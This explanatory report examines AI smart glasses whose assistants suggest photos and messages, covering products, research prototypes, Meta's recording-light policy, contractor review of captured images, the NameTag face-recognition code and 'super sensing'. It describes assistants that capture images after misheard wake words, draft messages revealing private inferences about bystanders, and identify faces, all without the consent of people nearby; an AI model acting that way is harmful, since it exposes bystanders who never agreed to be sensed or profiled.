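# Smart glasses that suggest photos and messages: bystander consent, recording signals and mistaken capture

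## What these glasses are and whom they affect

Smart glasses are spectacles with a small computer in the frame. Most models on sale in 2026 have a camera, several microphones, speakers near the ears and a wireless link to the owner's phone. They also run an AI assistant that can answer questions about what is in front of the camera. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (Gao, Sui and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 163 research papers, uses five criteria for such devices: a frame that people can wear like ordinary glasses, sensors on that frame, computing power or a connection to it, a design fit for repeated use in public, and an open view of the surroundings. The last criterion excludes virtual reality headsets, which cover the eyes.

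The wearer is the person who has the glasses on, and a bystander is anyone else within range of the camera or microphones. A friend across the table and a stranger two tables away are both bystanders. The wearer chose the glasses, accepted the maker's terms and can take them off. None of this is true of a bystander, who may not realise there is a camera because makers design the frames to look like ordinary eyewear.

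### The parts

*AI Smart Glasses for Wearable Intelligence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists the hardware of twelve products released between September 2023 and June 2026. Eleven of the makers disclose the camera's resolution, which in eight cases is 12 megapixels, enough for software to recognise objects and follow what is happening in a scene. The glasses have three to six microphones, and all but one of the products have two speakers. All twelve have a touch control. Motion sensors track head movement, which steadies the picture and can also let the wearer answer with a nod.

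Six of the twelve have a display, which shows a small image in one or both lenses. On the others, the assistant talks to the wearer through speakers that sit beside the ear without covering it, and people nearby hear little or nothing.

Most of these glasses have batteries of 200 to 300 milliamp-hours, compared with about 5,000 in a phone, so designers have to ration power. Yuan and colleagues describe a common arrangement that uses two chips. A very low-power chip stays on to listen for a wake phrase and track head movement, while the main processor stays in sleep mode until the wearer speaks or something relevant happens nearby. Xiaomi's AI Glasses and the RayNeo V4 both pair a low-power chip with a stronger one. Even the stronger chip cannot run the largest AI models, so the glasses handle simpler tasks themselves and send complex reasoning to a company's servers.

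Because of this arrangement, we need to distinguish sensing from capture, though people commonly call both "recording". Sensing means that the camera or microphone is on and software is processing its signal, whether or not anything is kept. Capture means that the glasses store or send a photo, video or sound recording that someone could later see or hear. Glasses that listen all day for a wake phrase are sensing the whole time but may capture nothing until the wearer gives a command.

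### Commands and suggestions

Most camera glasses take a picture, start a video or answer a question when the wearer presses a button or says a phrase. A newer kind of assistant also suggests actions that nobody asked for, which the wearer can accept, refuse or ignore.

A suggestion is only useful if it comes at the right moment, so the software has to work out what the wearer is doing and may want from images, sound, gaze, place and time. This process is called context inference. A camera that responds to commands comes on after the wearer decides to use it, but glasses that make suggestions need their sensors running before the wearer has decided anything, including through all the moments that turn out not to matter. Bystanders therefore spend much more time in front of a working camera.

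In their surveys, Yuan and colleagues list "proactive intelligence" as one of five open challenges, and Gao and colleagues list proactive assistance under human control as one of seven research directions. Developers are already working toward this kind of help, and an always-on prototype reported in 2026 goes further than any product on sale. Yuan and colleagues note that an assistant that acts on its own initiative may save the wearer effort, but it can also interrupt, expose sensitive details of a situation, or act on a guess about what the wearer wants.

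### From Google Glass to late 2026

Google began delivering Google Glass to selected buyers in April 2013, at $1,500 a pair. The glasses had a 5-megapixel camera and a small prism that put a display in the wearer's field of view. Wearers said "OK Glass" and then a command, such as "take a picture" or "send a message to" someone. Google opened sales to the American public in 2014 and ended the programme in January 2015, after a backlash over price and privacy in which strangers attacked some wearers. Google sold versions for factories and other workplaces until March 2023.

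The next important product was Ray-Ban Stories, which Facebook launched in September 2021 with EssilorLuxottica, the eyewear group that owns Ray-Ban. Facebook became Meta a few weeks later. The glasses had a standard Ray-Ban shape, two 5-megapixel cameras and no display. A tap on the side recorded a 30-second video while a small light came on. Their successor, Ray-Ban Meta, came out in October 2023 with a 12-megapixel camera, five microphones, livestreaming and a voice assistant called Meta AI.

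An update in April 2024 probably changed more than the new hardware did. It let the assistant process images from the camera, so a wearer could ask about a building or a menu. Until then, wearers had mainly used the camera to take photos and stream video. The assistant needs access to camera images before it can make suggestions based on what is in view.

Since then the range has grown to include both more expensive and cheaper models. The Meta Ray-Ban Display, on sale from September 2025 at $799, has a display in the right lens and comes with a wristband that turns muscle signals into commands. PYMNTS's *Meta and EssilorLuxottica Bet on $299 Smart Glasses* (2026) covers the June launch of a cheaper line called Meta Glasses. Meta has also added a model with audio and no camera, according to Engage's *Meta guida il mercato degli AI glasses* (2026). Google has returned to the market too. Izadi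 (2026), in *See our intelligent eyewear lineup and pre-order your pair*, announced glasses with a 12-megapixel camera and Google's Gemini assistant, engineered by Samsung and designed by the eyewear brands Warby Parker and Gentle Monster. Mehta (2026), in *You can finally pre-order Samsung's smart glasses with Android XR*, reports that they start at $395, work with the iPhone and some Samsung and Google phones, and reach buyers from December 10, 2026.

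It is hard to determine how many people wear these glasses. Cyprus Mail's *Global AI glasses shipments surge in 2025 as Meta dominates market* (2026) reports that the market researcher Omdia put worldwide shipments of AI glasses at 8.7 million in 2025, more than four times the 2024 figure, with 7.4 million of them from Meta. This is consistent with the manufacturer's own figure of more than 7 million units sold, given in EssilorLuxottica's *Q4/FY 2025 Results* (2026).

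Research firms' counts for 2026 differ. Omdia's *Global AI Glasses Shipments More Than Doubled in 1H26* (2026) reports 4.2 million units in the first half of the year, up 127% from the first half of 2025. Counterpoint puts growth over the same period at 263%, according to Horne's *The smart glasses market has more than doubled in the last year* (2026). IDC counts 3.547 million units of "smart eyewear" in the second quarter alone, up only 35.3%, according to TechNode's *Global smart eyewear shipments grow 35.3% in Q2* (2026). Different definitions presumably explain part of the gap.

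They may not explain all of it. If Omdia has not revised its figures, its two totals imply that nearly 7 million pairs shipped in the second half of 2025 and that shipments fell sharply after the holiday season, in the first half of 2026. Counterpoint's figures show shipments of glasses without a display rising 22% between the same two half-years, so it would be unwise to rely on any single growth rate.

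According to Counterpoint figures reported by Horne, glasses without a display made up 96% of shipments in the first half of 2026, and Meta accounted for 94% of those. For now, the typical device is a pair of Meta glasses that communicates with its wearer by sound.

Growth has also slowed. EssilorLuxottica's *Q2/H1 2026 Results* (2026) reports that revenue from AI glasses almost doubled in the second quarter. Its *Chiffre d'affaires T3* (2026) reports that the group's wearables revenue rose 20% in the third quarter, but the two figures are not directly comparable because wearables include hearing glasses. KSL's *Ray-Ban maker's shares jump as strong eyewear sales temper AI glasses worries*, a Reuters story from October 2026, confirms that growth slowed for the Ray-Ban smart glasses themselves and mentions privacy among investors' worries. IDC still expects yearly shipments of glasses without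 displays to roughly double between 2026 and 2030, in a forecast that Gao and colleagues cite.

### What the glasses are good for

It would be easy to write about these products as if their only purpose were to film people. Many wearers have better reasons.

Blind and low-vision people are the group that most clearly benefits. Camera glasses can describe a room, read a letter or sign aloud and give walking directions while the wearer's hands are busy with a cane or guide dog. A phone can do much of this too, but someone has to hold it up and aim it, which is awkward for a person who cannot see the screen. Help that comes without being requested is especially useful to blind people because they cannot ask about something they do not know is there, such as a "wet floor" sign that a sighted person would notice.

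Models with a display help travellers and people who are deaf or hard of hearing, because they can show live translations and captions of what a conversation partner is saying. The microphones must pick up this bystander's voice, since it is the speech the wearer wants translated or captioned.

Hands-free use of smart glasses dates back to at least 2013. In August of that year, a surgeon at Ohio State University wore Google Glass during an operation to consult a colleague elsewhere in the city, and said afterwards that he had often forgotten the device was there. In a seven-week Australian trial in 2014, five new mothers used Glass while nursing. The glasses displayed instructions, and a counsellor could see through the camera and advise them. The trial was far too small to prove much about health, but it shows why someone holding a baby might want a hands-free camera. A father at a school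 play might want one too, so that he can watch the stage instead of a phone screen.

Memory support is the least mature of these uses. Glasses could help a wearer recall where they left their keys, what a doctor told them or whom they met last week, which would matter most to people whose memory is failing. Yuan and colleagues cite EgoLife, a research project on helping with daily memory, as an early example, and they list lifelong personal memory among the unsolved problems.

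These purposes affect bystanders differently. To read a menu aloud, the glasses have to capture an image, but they can delete it a second later. To support memory, they have to keep something, if only notes, and most of what people want to remember about their day involves other people. The needs of blind wearers are therefore a much stronger argument for a camera that is often on than for a large store of pictures.

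### A birthday dinner

Suppose a guest at a restaurant party is wearing camera glasses with an assistant that makes suggestions. The lights go down and a waiter carries in a cake.

The glasses' camera and microphones are already on. The software infers a birthday from the candles, the singing, the time and the phone's location, and a voice only the wearer can hear offers to take a photo. The wearer murmurs yes, and the glasses store a picture. The assistant then drafts a short, warm message to a friend who could not come, attaches the picture and asks whether to send it.

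Someone wearing Google Glass in 2013 could have taken the same photo and sent much the same message by voice, but this wearer had not thought of doing either. Until the wearer murmured yes, the glasses had sensed the scene and made a suggestion but had not captured anything. If the wearer had refused, or had been singing too loudly to notice the offer, there would be no picture, but the software would still have processed the faces and voices of everyone in range. Sending the message is a further step because it puts the picture on a phone the wearer does not control.

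Four people are in the frame. The friend whose birthday it is expects to be photographed and will probably be glad of the picture. The guest on the friend's left dislikes being photographed and has never felt the need to explain why. This guest usually leans back or holds up a menu when somebody raises a phone, but nobody raises one tonight.

A child at the table behind them has turned round to look at the candles. The child is not part of the celebration and is too young to judge what happens to a picture, and the parents have never spoken to the wearer. The waiter holding the cake is in the middle of the shot. He can hardly walk away while he is working, and he could lose a tip or worse if he objects to a customer's glasses. He may also serve other customers wearing such glasses that week, whereas the guests are there for only one evening.

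The absent friend is out of range and so is not a bystander. If the wearer says yes a second time, the friend will have a picture of a child and a waiter whom neither the friend nor the wearer knows.

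## How an assistant gets from a camera image to a suggestion

The wearer hears the offer to photograph the cake as one short sentence, but the software takes several steps to produce it. Once something triggers the software, it has to get an image, describe what the image shows, choose an action worth proposing, and find a way to propose it in a noisy restaurant. The wearer can accept or decline only after these steps.

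*Sensible Agent* (Lee, Li and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at Google, gives an unusually full account of this chain. It describes a prototype that follows the scene through a camera, proposes help and accepts a nod or a hum as an answer. The prototype runs on a headset much bulkier than glasses, and its test scenes are everyday activities such as reading a menu, riding a bus and cooking, none of which involves taking a photo. But an assistant that offers to take photos would need the same steps, so the prototype is a good guide to what has to happen at the restaurant table before the wearer hears anything.

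### From a pause to an offer

The process starts with a trigger, such as a pause in the wearer's activity or a gaze that rests on one thing. The software then sends a single frame of the camera's video to a vision-language model, an AI model that can describe images and reason about them. Lee and colleagues used GPT-4o, a 2024 model that runs on OpenAI's servers.

Software can detect a pause or a fixed gaze only if a sensor is already running, and designs differ in which sensor they use. The low-power chip that Yuan and colleagues describe can track head movement while the camera is off, so software can detect a pause without images. *AI for Service* (2025) instead uses video from Xiaomi glasses. A small model searches the video for moments when a museum visitor might want a guide, while a larger one describes the exhibits and the surroundings. An assistant that has to notice a birthday cake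 is closer to the museum design, because a cake can arrive without the wearer pausing or staring at anything.

The model uses the camera frame to identify the kind of place, whether the wearer's hands are full, whether a conversation is going on and whether other people are present. A separate sound classifier supplies the noise level. Lee and colleagues have the model write out its reasoning in steps to make the description more accurate. The frame doesn't show whether the wearer knows the place or is in a hurry, so the experimenters typed in those facts. The resulting few lines of text already include bystanders, even if only in phrases such as "crowded" or "talking to a friend".

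Lee and colleagues divide the next steps between two modules, which they call "what" and "how". The "what" module picks an action and a format for proposing it. Its instructions to the model contain six worked examples, each with a situation, reasoning and a suggestion. In one, a shopper is hurrying through a noisy grocery store with a cart. The reasoning is that someone whose eyes and hands are busy can most easily deal with a spoken yes-or-no question, and the suggestion is to read out the shopping list. Given a new situation, the model produces reasoning and a suggestion in the same form. It extends the pattern from the examples instead of following fixed rules, such as one connecting candles with photographs, which makes the assistant flexible but its suggestions hard to predict.

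The "how" module chooses between sound, text on the display, or both, and determines which kinds of reply the assistant will accept. In a very quiet or very loud public place it may show text without sound, while a cyclist would get a spoken prompt. Lee and colleagues found the choice of channel so closely tied to the other module's choice of action that their prototype makes both choices together and selects the kinds of reply afterward.

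When the wearer accepts a suggestion, the model uses the context and the chosen option to write a response, such as a few facts about a painting, and the headset reads the response aloud. At this point, a photo assistant would take the picture or a messaging assistant would send the draft.

In 20 trials, the model took an average of 6.2 seconds to produce a suggestion, not counting the wearer's response time. At a birthday dinner, the candles might well be out by then. Newer models are probably faster, but any delay gives designers a reason to keep the sensors running and hold the last few seconds in memory, so the glasses can still save the moment after the wearer says yes.

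### Three formats and several ways to answer

The prototype can present a suggestion in three formats, depending largely on how confident the prediction is. If several actions seem plausible, the wearer gets a multiple-choice question. If one action stands out, the wearer gets a yes-or-no question. When an action is very likely to be welcome and the stakes are low, the assistant shows only a small icon at the edge of the wearer's view. A birthday photo would probably be low-stakes for the wearer, but it might not be for the guest who avoids cameras. Lee and colleagues do not specify for whom the stakes have to be low.

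The wearer can reply in several ways:

- A nod or a shake of the head answers a yes-or-no question. For multiple choice, the wearer tilts their head about 17 degrees to the left or right, or about 23 degrees back.
- A thumbs up or down, or one to three raised fingers, works if the wearer holds the gesture for a second.
- Looking at a button selects it after 3.5 seconds. The prototype has no real eye tracking here and uses the direction of the head instead.
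- A single word such as "yes" or "two" will do, and so will a short sound such as "uh-huh".

The software switches off any method that does not suit the situation. For example, it ignores speech in a noisy place and does not use gaze when the question comes only as sound, since there is nothing to look at.

Most smart glasses on sale have no display to show an icon, so they would have to play the question through their speakers and accept a nod, a touch or a murmur as the answer, as in the restaurant.

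### What the Google studies measured

The preference for quiet replies came from a one-hour workshop with 12 people from inside Google. Nine wanted suggestions during predictable routines, and six wanted them where speaking aloud would be awkward. Ten proposed answering with hand gestures and five with head movements. One liked the idea that they could "slightly nod or shake my head without anyone noticing". Three wanted carrying on with a task to count as a yes. That makes sense for the next step of a recipe, but with photos it would mean that the glasses capture a scene unless the wearer objects.

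Lee and colleagues then asked 40 people, most of whom had already used augmented-reality devices, to imagine themselves in invented scenes. The 48 scenes were variations on six everyday activities, with changes such as a companion at the table, full hands or a shortage of time. For each of 24 scenes, participants typed what they would want an assistant to do, picked a format and a channel, and rated how useful the help would be. This produced 960 entries, and the researchers analysed the 937 rated above the minimum for usefulness. Because the task was to think of something the assistant could do, these figures don't show that people want help in 98% of everyday moments.

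Multiple choice was the most popular format overall (42%), followed by yes-or-no questions (36%) and icons (22%). Multiple choice rose to 50% in unfamiliar places, yes-or-no questions to 48% under time pressure, and icons to 40% in socially sensitive scenes. People imagining a museum or restaurant often chose a silent, visual prompt. By the researchers' count, only 23 of 240 pairs of person and activity showed a consistent preference for one format, although 240 looks too high if each person covered three of the six activities.

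The largest group of requests, 134 of them, was for suggestions while the wearer was with someone else. One person wanted the assistant to "show vegan options for my friend", which requires the software to know something about the friend.

Finally, ten people from the same company tried the prototype and compared it with an ordinary voice assistant. Half of the activities took place in 360-degree video and half on staged sets. On a standard 0-to-100 workload questionnaire, participants rated the effort at 20 with Sensible Agent and 67 with the voice assistant. They also preferred Sensible Agent, rating it 6.0 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.8 for the voice assistant. Exchanges took longer with Sensible Agent, averaging 28.5 seconds compared with 16.4 by voice, because the prototype first had to ask and the wearer then had to answer.

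The gaps in the effort ratings are so large that the saving is probably real, even with ten participants who worked for the company that built the system. It is unclear whether the saving would hold outside the laboratory. Participants tapped the headset when they were ready, and an experimenter then started the assistant. The test therefore skipped choosing the right moment to ask, which is likely to be the hardest step in practice. The number of unwanted offers and mistaken captures will depend on that choice. Lee and colleagues describe the findings as preliminary and name timing as an open problem.

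The studies also measured nothing about bystanders, and treated other people only as a feature of the wearer's situation, like noise or dim light. More recent work on evaluation has the same gap. *A Benchmarking Framework for Context-aware XR Interfaces* (Cho, Lafreniere and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common test for software that brings up useful functions on headsets and glasses. The test scores each method by how much navigating and searching the user still has to do, so a method could score very well even if it bothered people nearby.

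### Quiet replies and the people nearby

When a Google Glass wearer said "take a picture" aloud, the command served as an unintended warning to anyone close enough to hear. Sensible Agent instead prompts the wearer silently or in their ear, and the wearer can answer with a nod or a hum.

People nod and hum constantly when they listen. If the birthday friend is telling a story and the wearer nods, the friend will assume that the nod is a response to the story, when it could be permission to take a photo. The software can misread a nod too. Lee and colleagues mention someone who nods unintentionally while saying "no".

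The prototype also offers more discreet ways to respond when the wearer is engaged with other people, because workshop participants did not want to talk to a machine or make large gestures in front of others. As a result, bystanders lose the most obvious cues that the wearer is using the assistant.

Wearers have good reasons to want low-effort interaction. One participant in the user test said it made particular sense when a friend wanted their attention during a conversation. A spoken command would interrupt the friend, and many people would feel foolish giving one in a quiet museum. But that awkward command also alerts everyone else, so designers who remove it need to provide another signal.

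### Predicting what the wearer will want to do

Sensible Agent mostly offers information and reminders. *OmniActions* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2024), earlier work from Meta, addresses the step from seeing something to saving or sharing it. In a five-day diary study, 39 people recorded things they saw or heard and wanted to act on, along with where they were, what they were doing and what they wanted to do with each thing. They could describe sounds in writing.

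Participants made 382 diary entries. They wanted to save something in 47.4% of them, share something in 45.9%, and look something up in 32.1%. The percentages add up to more than 100% because people often wanted to do several things in a row, such as keeping a memorable moment and then sending it to their family. An assistant that learned from these diaries would therefore offer to save and share things more than anything else.

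OmniActions first turns images and sound into text: an image caption, a list of objects, any visible writing, labels for the sounds and a transcript of speech. A language model then reasons about this text and predicts the action, choosing from seven general categories or 17 specific ones. Given three guesses, GPT-4 was 94.3% accurate on the general categories, but a program that always answered "save, share, look up" would have scored 78.1%. With one guess, GPT-4 scored 60.3%, compared with 47.4% for always answering "save".

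The specific categories matter more to bystanders, since they separate sending a picture to a relative from posting it on Instagram. On these categories, the model's first guess scored 44.4%, only five points more than always answering "share with others". Today's models would probably do better, but the test used only moments when people already wanted to act, so it did not measure how often an assistant would make unwanted suggestions.

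When the model had three guesses at the specific action, adding the participant's location and activity to its input raised accuracy from 52.5% to 67.1%. Most of the gain came from activity. Participants in the diary study supplied this information themselves, but glasses would have to infer it from their sensors, which gives developers an incentive to collect more sensor data.

Li and colleagues also built a phone app. It processes an image only after the user taps a button, but it transcribes speech continuously and keeps the last five seconds of the transcript. Speech from people nearby is therefore transcribed even if the user never taps. For the diary study, Meta's legal requirements did not allow the researchers to collect audio or video that might identify someone, so they could not include transcribed speech in their accuracy tests.

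### Offering a photo

PANDALens comes closest to the offer at the birthday dinner. Cai, Janaka and colleagues built it to help travellers document a trip while they are still on it (*PANDALens*, 2024). It runs on see-through display glasses and looks for signs that the wearer is interested in something. It then invites them to take a photo or add a comment, and uses a language model to turn the material into a written account. *Demonstrating PANDALens* (Janaka, Cai and colleagues) states a broader aim, to "detect interesting moments" in daily activities.

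The assistant bases its suggestions on the wearer's behaviour and surroundings. At a restaurant, for example, it might offer a photo if the wearer looks at a cake for a long time or says something like "how lovely".

Cai and colleagues compared PANDALens with a smartphone alternative in a real travel scenario. They report that PANDALens improved the writing and made the trip more enjoyable, with less effort for the traveller. This is plausible, since someone who does not have to keep getting out a phone can pay more attention to the place.

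All of these benefits go to the traveller. An assistant that keeps offering photos will probably also lead the wearer to take extra ones, including some with strangers in the background. *CRAFT* (2026), a later paper about writing fiction with smart glasses, describes PANDALens as a system that "co-captures travel moments with users". The phrase is apt because the software influences how many photos the wearer takes and what they show, even if the wearer agrees to each one.

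### Offering a message

A photo of the table shows roughly what anyone in the restaurant could have seen, but a message can contain a conclusion. Suppose one guest, Ruth, has not touched her champagne, and the assistant drafts, "Everyone is toasting you, even Ruth with her glass of water!" The absent friend may conclude that Ruth is pregnant, ill or trying to stop drinking. Ruth does not know that the glasses registered what she was drinking, and she cannot stop the message or explain.

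A photo might show the same glass of water, but the friend would have to notice it and wonder about it, whereas the draft mentions it explicitly. The draft may also be wrong, because Ruth could have finished her champagne before the toast, and someone who receives only the text cannot check. The friend will read it as the wearer's own remark, although the wearer may only have nodded at a sentence that sounded cheerful. The wearer can usually delete a mistaken photo before anyone else sees it, but not a message that has already been sent.

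*SocialMind* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) presents a system built for smart glasses that suggests what to say next in a live conversation. It uses the other person's facial expressions, gestures and distance, and infers the interests and background of both people. Only the wearer sees the suggestions, but once the software has written such a profile, it could use it in a message to someone else without further sensing. In the paper's survey of 60 people, 70% wanted an assistant to tell them about the other person's interests and background. At first, 88.3% said they would talk to someone who used such an assistant, but only 63.3% were willing to continue once the survey raised the possibility of image capture.

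People have long told absent friends who came to a party and who was not drinking, without needing software to do it. A message can also reveal less than a photo. "Happy birthday from all of us" shows no faces, so it doesn't expose the child at the next table as the picture would. Many useful messages concern only the wearer. For instance, participants in the Google workshop wanted help with messages when they were running late. Drafts that describe someone else are the problem, and a cautious designer could leave those for the wearer to write.

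### What a refusal leaves in place

If the wearer shakes their head when the assistant offers to photograph the cake, the assistant doesn't take the picture. But by then the software has sent at least one frame for analysis, and a model has produced a description of the scene. If the analysis ran on a company's server, whether the frame is kept depends on how that service handles its data, not on the wearer's answer.

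*AiGet* (2025), an assistant that offers interesting facts about the wearer's surroundings, follows the same order as Google's prototype. It analyses gaze, the scene and a profile of the wearer before it offers anything. A faster model or a better way to say no would not change this order.

Some suggestions don't need the camera. If the wearer's calendar lists a birthday and the phone is at a restaurant, the assistant could offer early in the evening to take a photo later. The timing would be worse because the assistant could not detect the cake arriving, but the camera could stay off until the wearer agreed. Developers could use this approach to reduce sensing on routine occasions, but it would not alert a blind wearer to the "wet floor" sign.

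Refusing a suggestion may even add to the data the system keeps. In the full design of Sensible Agent, the assistant learns from earlier replies. If a diner shakes their head at dish recommendations and asks for a translation of the menu, the assistant would offer a translation first at the next restaurant. To do this, the software has to store some description of the situation with the reply. The current prototype keeps no such history, but a version that did could reduce unwanted photo offers only by storing information about the dinners at which the wearer had refused them.

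## What counts as being recorded

If the wearer shakes their head to decline a suggested photo, most people at the table would say nobody recorded them, even though software has already analysed the scene. A guest might accept the analysis but mind a stored description, or accept both and still object to a stranger in another country looking at the picture. People use "recorded" for all three.

### Six events at one dinner

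Each of the following would affect the guest on the birthday friend's left, who dislikes being photographed, in a different way.

1. The glasses sense a frame and discard it. The software checks the picture for something like a cake and deletes it within a second or so. Nobody can look at the guest afterwards. But a frame with candles in it may lead to the offer of a photo, so even this makes it likelier that the guest ends up in one.
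2. The software keeps a text description. The picture is gone, but a sentence such as "the guest next to the cake hid behind a menu" remains, and the wearer can search for it months later. Holding up a menu spoils a photo, but it only gives a description one more thing to mention.
3. The glasses save an image. The wearer now has a likeness of the guest to show other people. The guest can ask the wearer to delete it, if they know it exists.
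4. The image goes to a company's server. Deleting the wearer's copy may no longer be enough, and the guest may have no account with the company and no obvious way to ask.
5. A human reviewer sees the image. Companies pay people to check how well an assistant answered, and one of them may open the picture. The reviewer probably won't know who the guest is, but people can feel exposed in front of strangers too.
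6. Software identifies the face. Everyone at the table already knows the guest, so little changes that evening. Later, however, someone could search for the guest by name and find the picture. For the waiter, whom the wearer has never met, a name could lead to a home address.

These events can happen in a different order. An assistant can upload an image without adding it to the wearer's photo collection, and a phone can recognise a face and then delete the picture. A maker's promise not to save photos therefore doesn't cover descriptions or face recognition.

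### Where Meta draws the line

Meta's *Bystander Privacy* (2025) distinguishes two uses of the camera. "Active capture" means taking photos and videos that the wearer wants to keep. "AI features" use the camera to answer a question about the surroundings, such as what to cook with the food on a shop's shelves. The recording light signals active capture and livestreaming, but Meta leaves it off for AI features and instead promises other protections, such as removing key identifying information. The first Ray-Ban Meta glasses, from 2023, are an exception because their hardware design makes the light come on for every use of the camera.

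In one of Meta's examples, people in a restaurant may want to know that someone is photographing them, since the wearer may share the picture. But a wearer who asks for a translation of the menu only wants help and doesn't plan to save or share anything. Meta also argues that people would soon stop noticing a light that blinked during every AI interaction.

Meta (2026) kept to the same boundary in a July FAQ, which also announced an update against tampering with the light. The company wrote that the light blinks whenever the glasses capture content "for your gallery", meaning the wearer's collection of photos and videos. Biometric Update's *AI glasses reveal widening gap between Meta’s privacy safeguards and AI ambitions* points out that this wording is narrow, since Meta does not promise a light whenever the camera or microphones supply information to an AI service.

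Smart glasses have captured a bystander once an image of that person reaches a server in a form that someone could look at, even if the picture never appears in the wearer's gallery. Meta's help page says that a wearer who starts a request with "Hey Meta, look and..." is asking the assistant to "take a photo to use in its response". If the wearer asks for a translation of a menu and a restaurant guest is sitting behind it, the guest is in that photo. Meta sorts images by what the wearer wants them for, which makes some sense because most guests have more to fear from a picture on Instagram than from a translated menu. But bystanders are affected by where the image goes, whatever the wearer wanted it for.

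### The reviewers in Nairobi

In late February 2026, the Swedish newspapers *Svenska Dagbladet* and *Göteborgs-Posten* published interviews with workers at Sama, an outsourcing company in Nairobi that labelled images and video from Meta's glasses to help train Meta's AI. The workers described seeing people undress, use the toilet and have sex, as well as bank cards and financial documents. One worker said of the people in the videos, "I don't think they know, because if they knew they wouldn't be recording" (Gioino, 2026, *Meta promised it wouldn’t spy on you with its AI smart glasses*). In one case, a pair of glasses left on a bedside table filmed the wearer's partner, who had never agreed to it.

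UploadVR's *Subcontractors See Intimate Meta AI Visual Queries From Smart Glasses* explains where the material came from. The reviewers rated the assistant's answers and saw what the camera had taken so that it could answer, including video clips from a feature for continuous conversation. Meta and its contractors do not look at the photos and videos in a wearer's gallery. Since an update in late 2024, the assistant has automatically determined whether a question needs a picture, so if it wrongly detects "Hey Meta", it can take a picture that the wearer never asked for. UploadVR's explanation fits the worker's remark well. It also means that strangers were looking at images from the AI features, for which Meta considers the light unnecessary.

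UploadVR accepts Meta's statement that the light always comes on when the glasses capture imagery, but this seems to conflict with *Bystander Privacy*, except in the case of the 2023 model.

A Meta spokesperson said that contractors sometimes review content people share with Meta AI, as the company's privacy policy states, and that the company first filters the content to protect privacy, including by blurring faces. According to Digital Watch's *EU pressures Meta over alleged smart glasses privacy breaches*, the workers said that the blurring failed often enough to leave people identifiable. Even when the blurring works, the reviewer can see the person's body and bedroom.

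Accounts differ on how much choice wearers had. Gioino says the footage came from people who opted into sharing data for AI training, whereas UploadVR and The Decoder report that wearers cannot turn the processing off. The partner in the bedroom had no choice in either account. Human review is also common at other companies, but UploadVR notes that Apple made it opt-in for Siri after a similar scandal in 2019.

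None of these accounts gives the share of images that reviewers open, so the chance that a reviewer sees a particular birthday dinner may be tiny. The evidence comes mainly from workers who spoke to journalists, but several described much the same things, and Meta confirmed in its reply that the practice exists.

Meta ended its contract with Sama less than two months after the story appeared. On 16 April, Sama gave 1,108 employees six days' notice that they would lose their jobs, according to The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract*. Meta said that Sama did not meet its standards. Sama said it knew of no failure, and a co-founder of the Africa Tech Workers Movement accused Meta of punishing the workers for speaking out. Perrigo (2026) reports in *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* that Sama began to liquidate in November and blamed lawsuits.

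Human review can continue after one contract ends. In July, *Meta added a privacy-safety feature to its AI glasses* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) still reported that contractors may sometimes review media that wearers share with Meta AI.

### NameTag

In early June 2026, the magazine *Wired* reported that the Meta AI app, which wearers install on their phones to use the glasses, contained code for a face-recognition feature that Meta internally called NameTag. *Meta’s smart glasses face-recognition plans may be further along than you realize* (Horne, 2026) reports that the feature's core parts had been in the app since as early as January, although Meta said it was only exploring the technology. Ordinary wearers could not switch the feature on.

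The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, examined the app and confirmed the finding. The software turns each new face in view into a faceprint, a series of 2,048 numbers that represents the person's facial features, and compares it with the faceprints in the wearer's own database. In a simple test, another researcher connected a phone to a computer, added a face to the database by hand and found that the glasses recognized it when it came into view.

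*Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app* (Constantin, 2026) reports that NameTag also stored, on the wearer's phone, faces it did not recognise. At the dinner, these could have included the waiter's and the child's. A faceprint is 2,048 numbers rather than a picture, so nobody could recognise the child by looking at it, but software could use it to match a boy at the bus stop on Thursday to the child who turned round to look at the candles.

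Constantin reports that Meta removed the code one day after *Wired* found it, and that Meta denied the timing was related. Quintin and Alajaji credit the public outcry in *VICTORY* (2026), written for EFF. The removal may not be permanent. Biometric Update links face recognition code in the app to a supplier, Rank One Computing, and says Meta's licence with the firm reportedly remained active.

Companies often put unfinished features into their apps and later abandon them, so the code does not prove that Meta had decided to launch NameTag. But EFF cites an internal Meta document that proposed releasing face recognition when groups likely to criticize it would be busy with other concerns, so Meta seems to have been seriously considering a release.

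Removing the code also does not stop other people from adding face recognition. In 2024, two Harvard students streamed images from Ray-Ban Meta glasses to PimEyes, a face search engine, and got back names, addresses and telephone numbers from public sources. Meta answered that the same software would work with almost any camera. This is true, although a waiter is more likely to notice a phone pointed at his face. The software can also identify people in a saved picture long after the dinner. A friend who receives the photo could look up the waiter's name next year, even if the wearer had no interest in it.

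### Super sensing

In July 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that Meta was testing glasses that work much more like the assistant at the birthday dinner. According to UploadVR's *Meta Still Internally Debating Privacy Of Always-On AI Glasses*, the prototype takes an image every few seconds and captures sound continuously. An AI model keeps analysing both and uploads its analysis to Meta's servers as text. Meta internally calls the feature "super sensing". It could remind wearers to pick up their keys, or to buy ingredients for dinner as they walk past a shop.

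If "every few seconds" means every five, the glasses would take 1,440 images during a two-hour dinner and capture everyone's conversation. The wearer could not open the images or play back the sound, and Meta would not store either after processing, so the plan at the time of the report was to leave the recording light off. Tom's Guide's *I praised Meta’s smart glasses privacy update yesterday* adds that executives wanted to avoid "LED fatigue", the same worry about an overused light that Meta had raised in 2025. Meta had not made a final decision, and people inside the company were still arguing about it.

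Android Authority's *Thought Meta's smart glasses were creepy?* (2026), citing the *Financial Times* report, also states that Meta could use a software update to add super sensing to glasses people already own, and that the company was exploring whether to train its AI models on data the glasses collect.

Meta declined to discuss internal prototypes. Its spokesperson, Dina El-Kassaby, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the company builds privacy in "from the ground up" and that both wearers and the people around them need to love the glasses. El-Kassaby cited Meta's Aria research glasses, which help people "without capturing photos and videos the way traditional cameras work". That description might also fit super sensing, because nobody would ever see the pictures, even though the camera would still take them.

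Meta's published rules for testing prototypes require a light to be on while the cameras are in use, and testers may not use the devices in bathrooms, places of worship or doctors' offices. If Meta sold super sensing with the light off, as it reportedly plans to, bystanders would get less warning from a finished product than those rules require for a prototype.

A guest who avoids cameras would not notice super sensing, because nobody would raise a phone, no light would come on and no photo would appear online afterwards. The glasses would have captured nothing by Meta's definition, but a description of the guest's evening might still be on a server.

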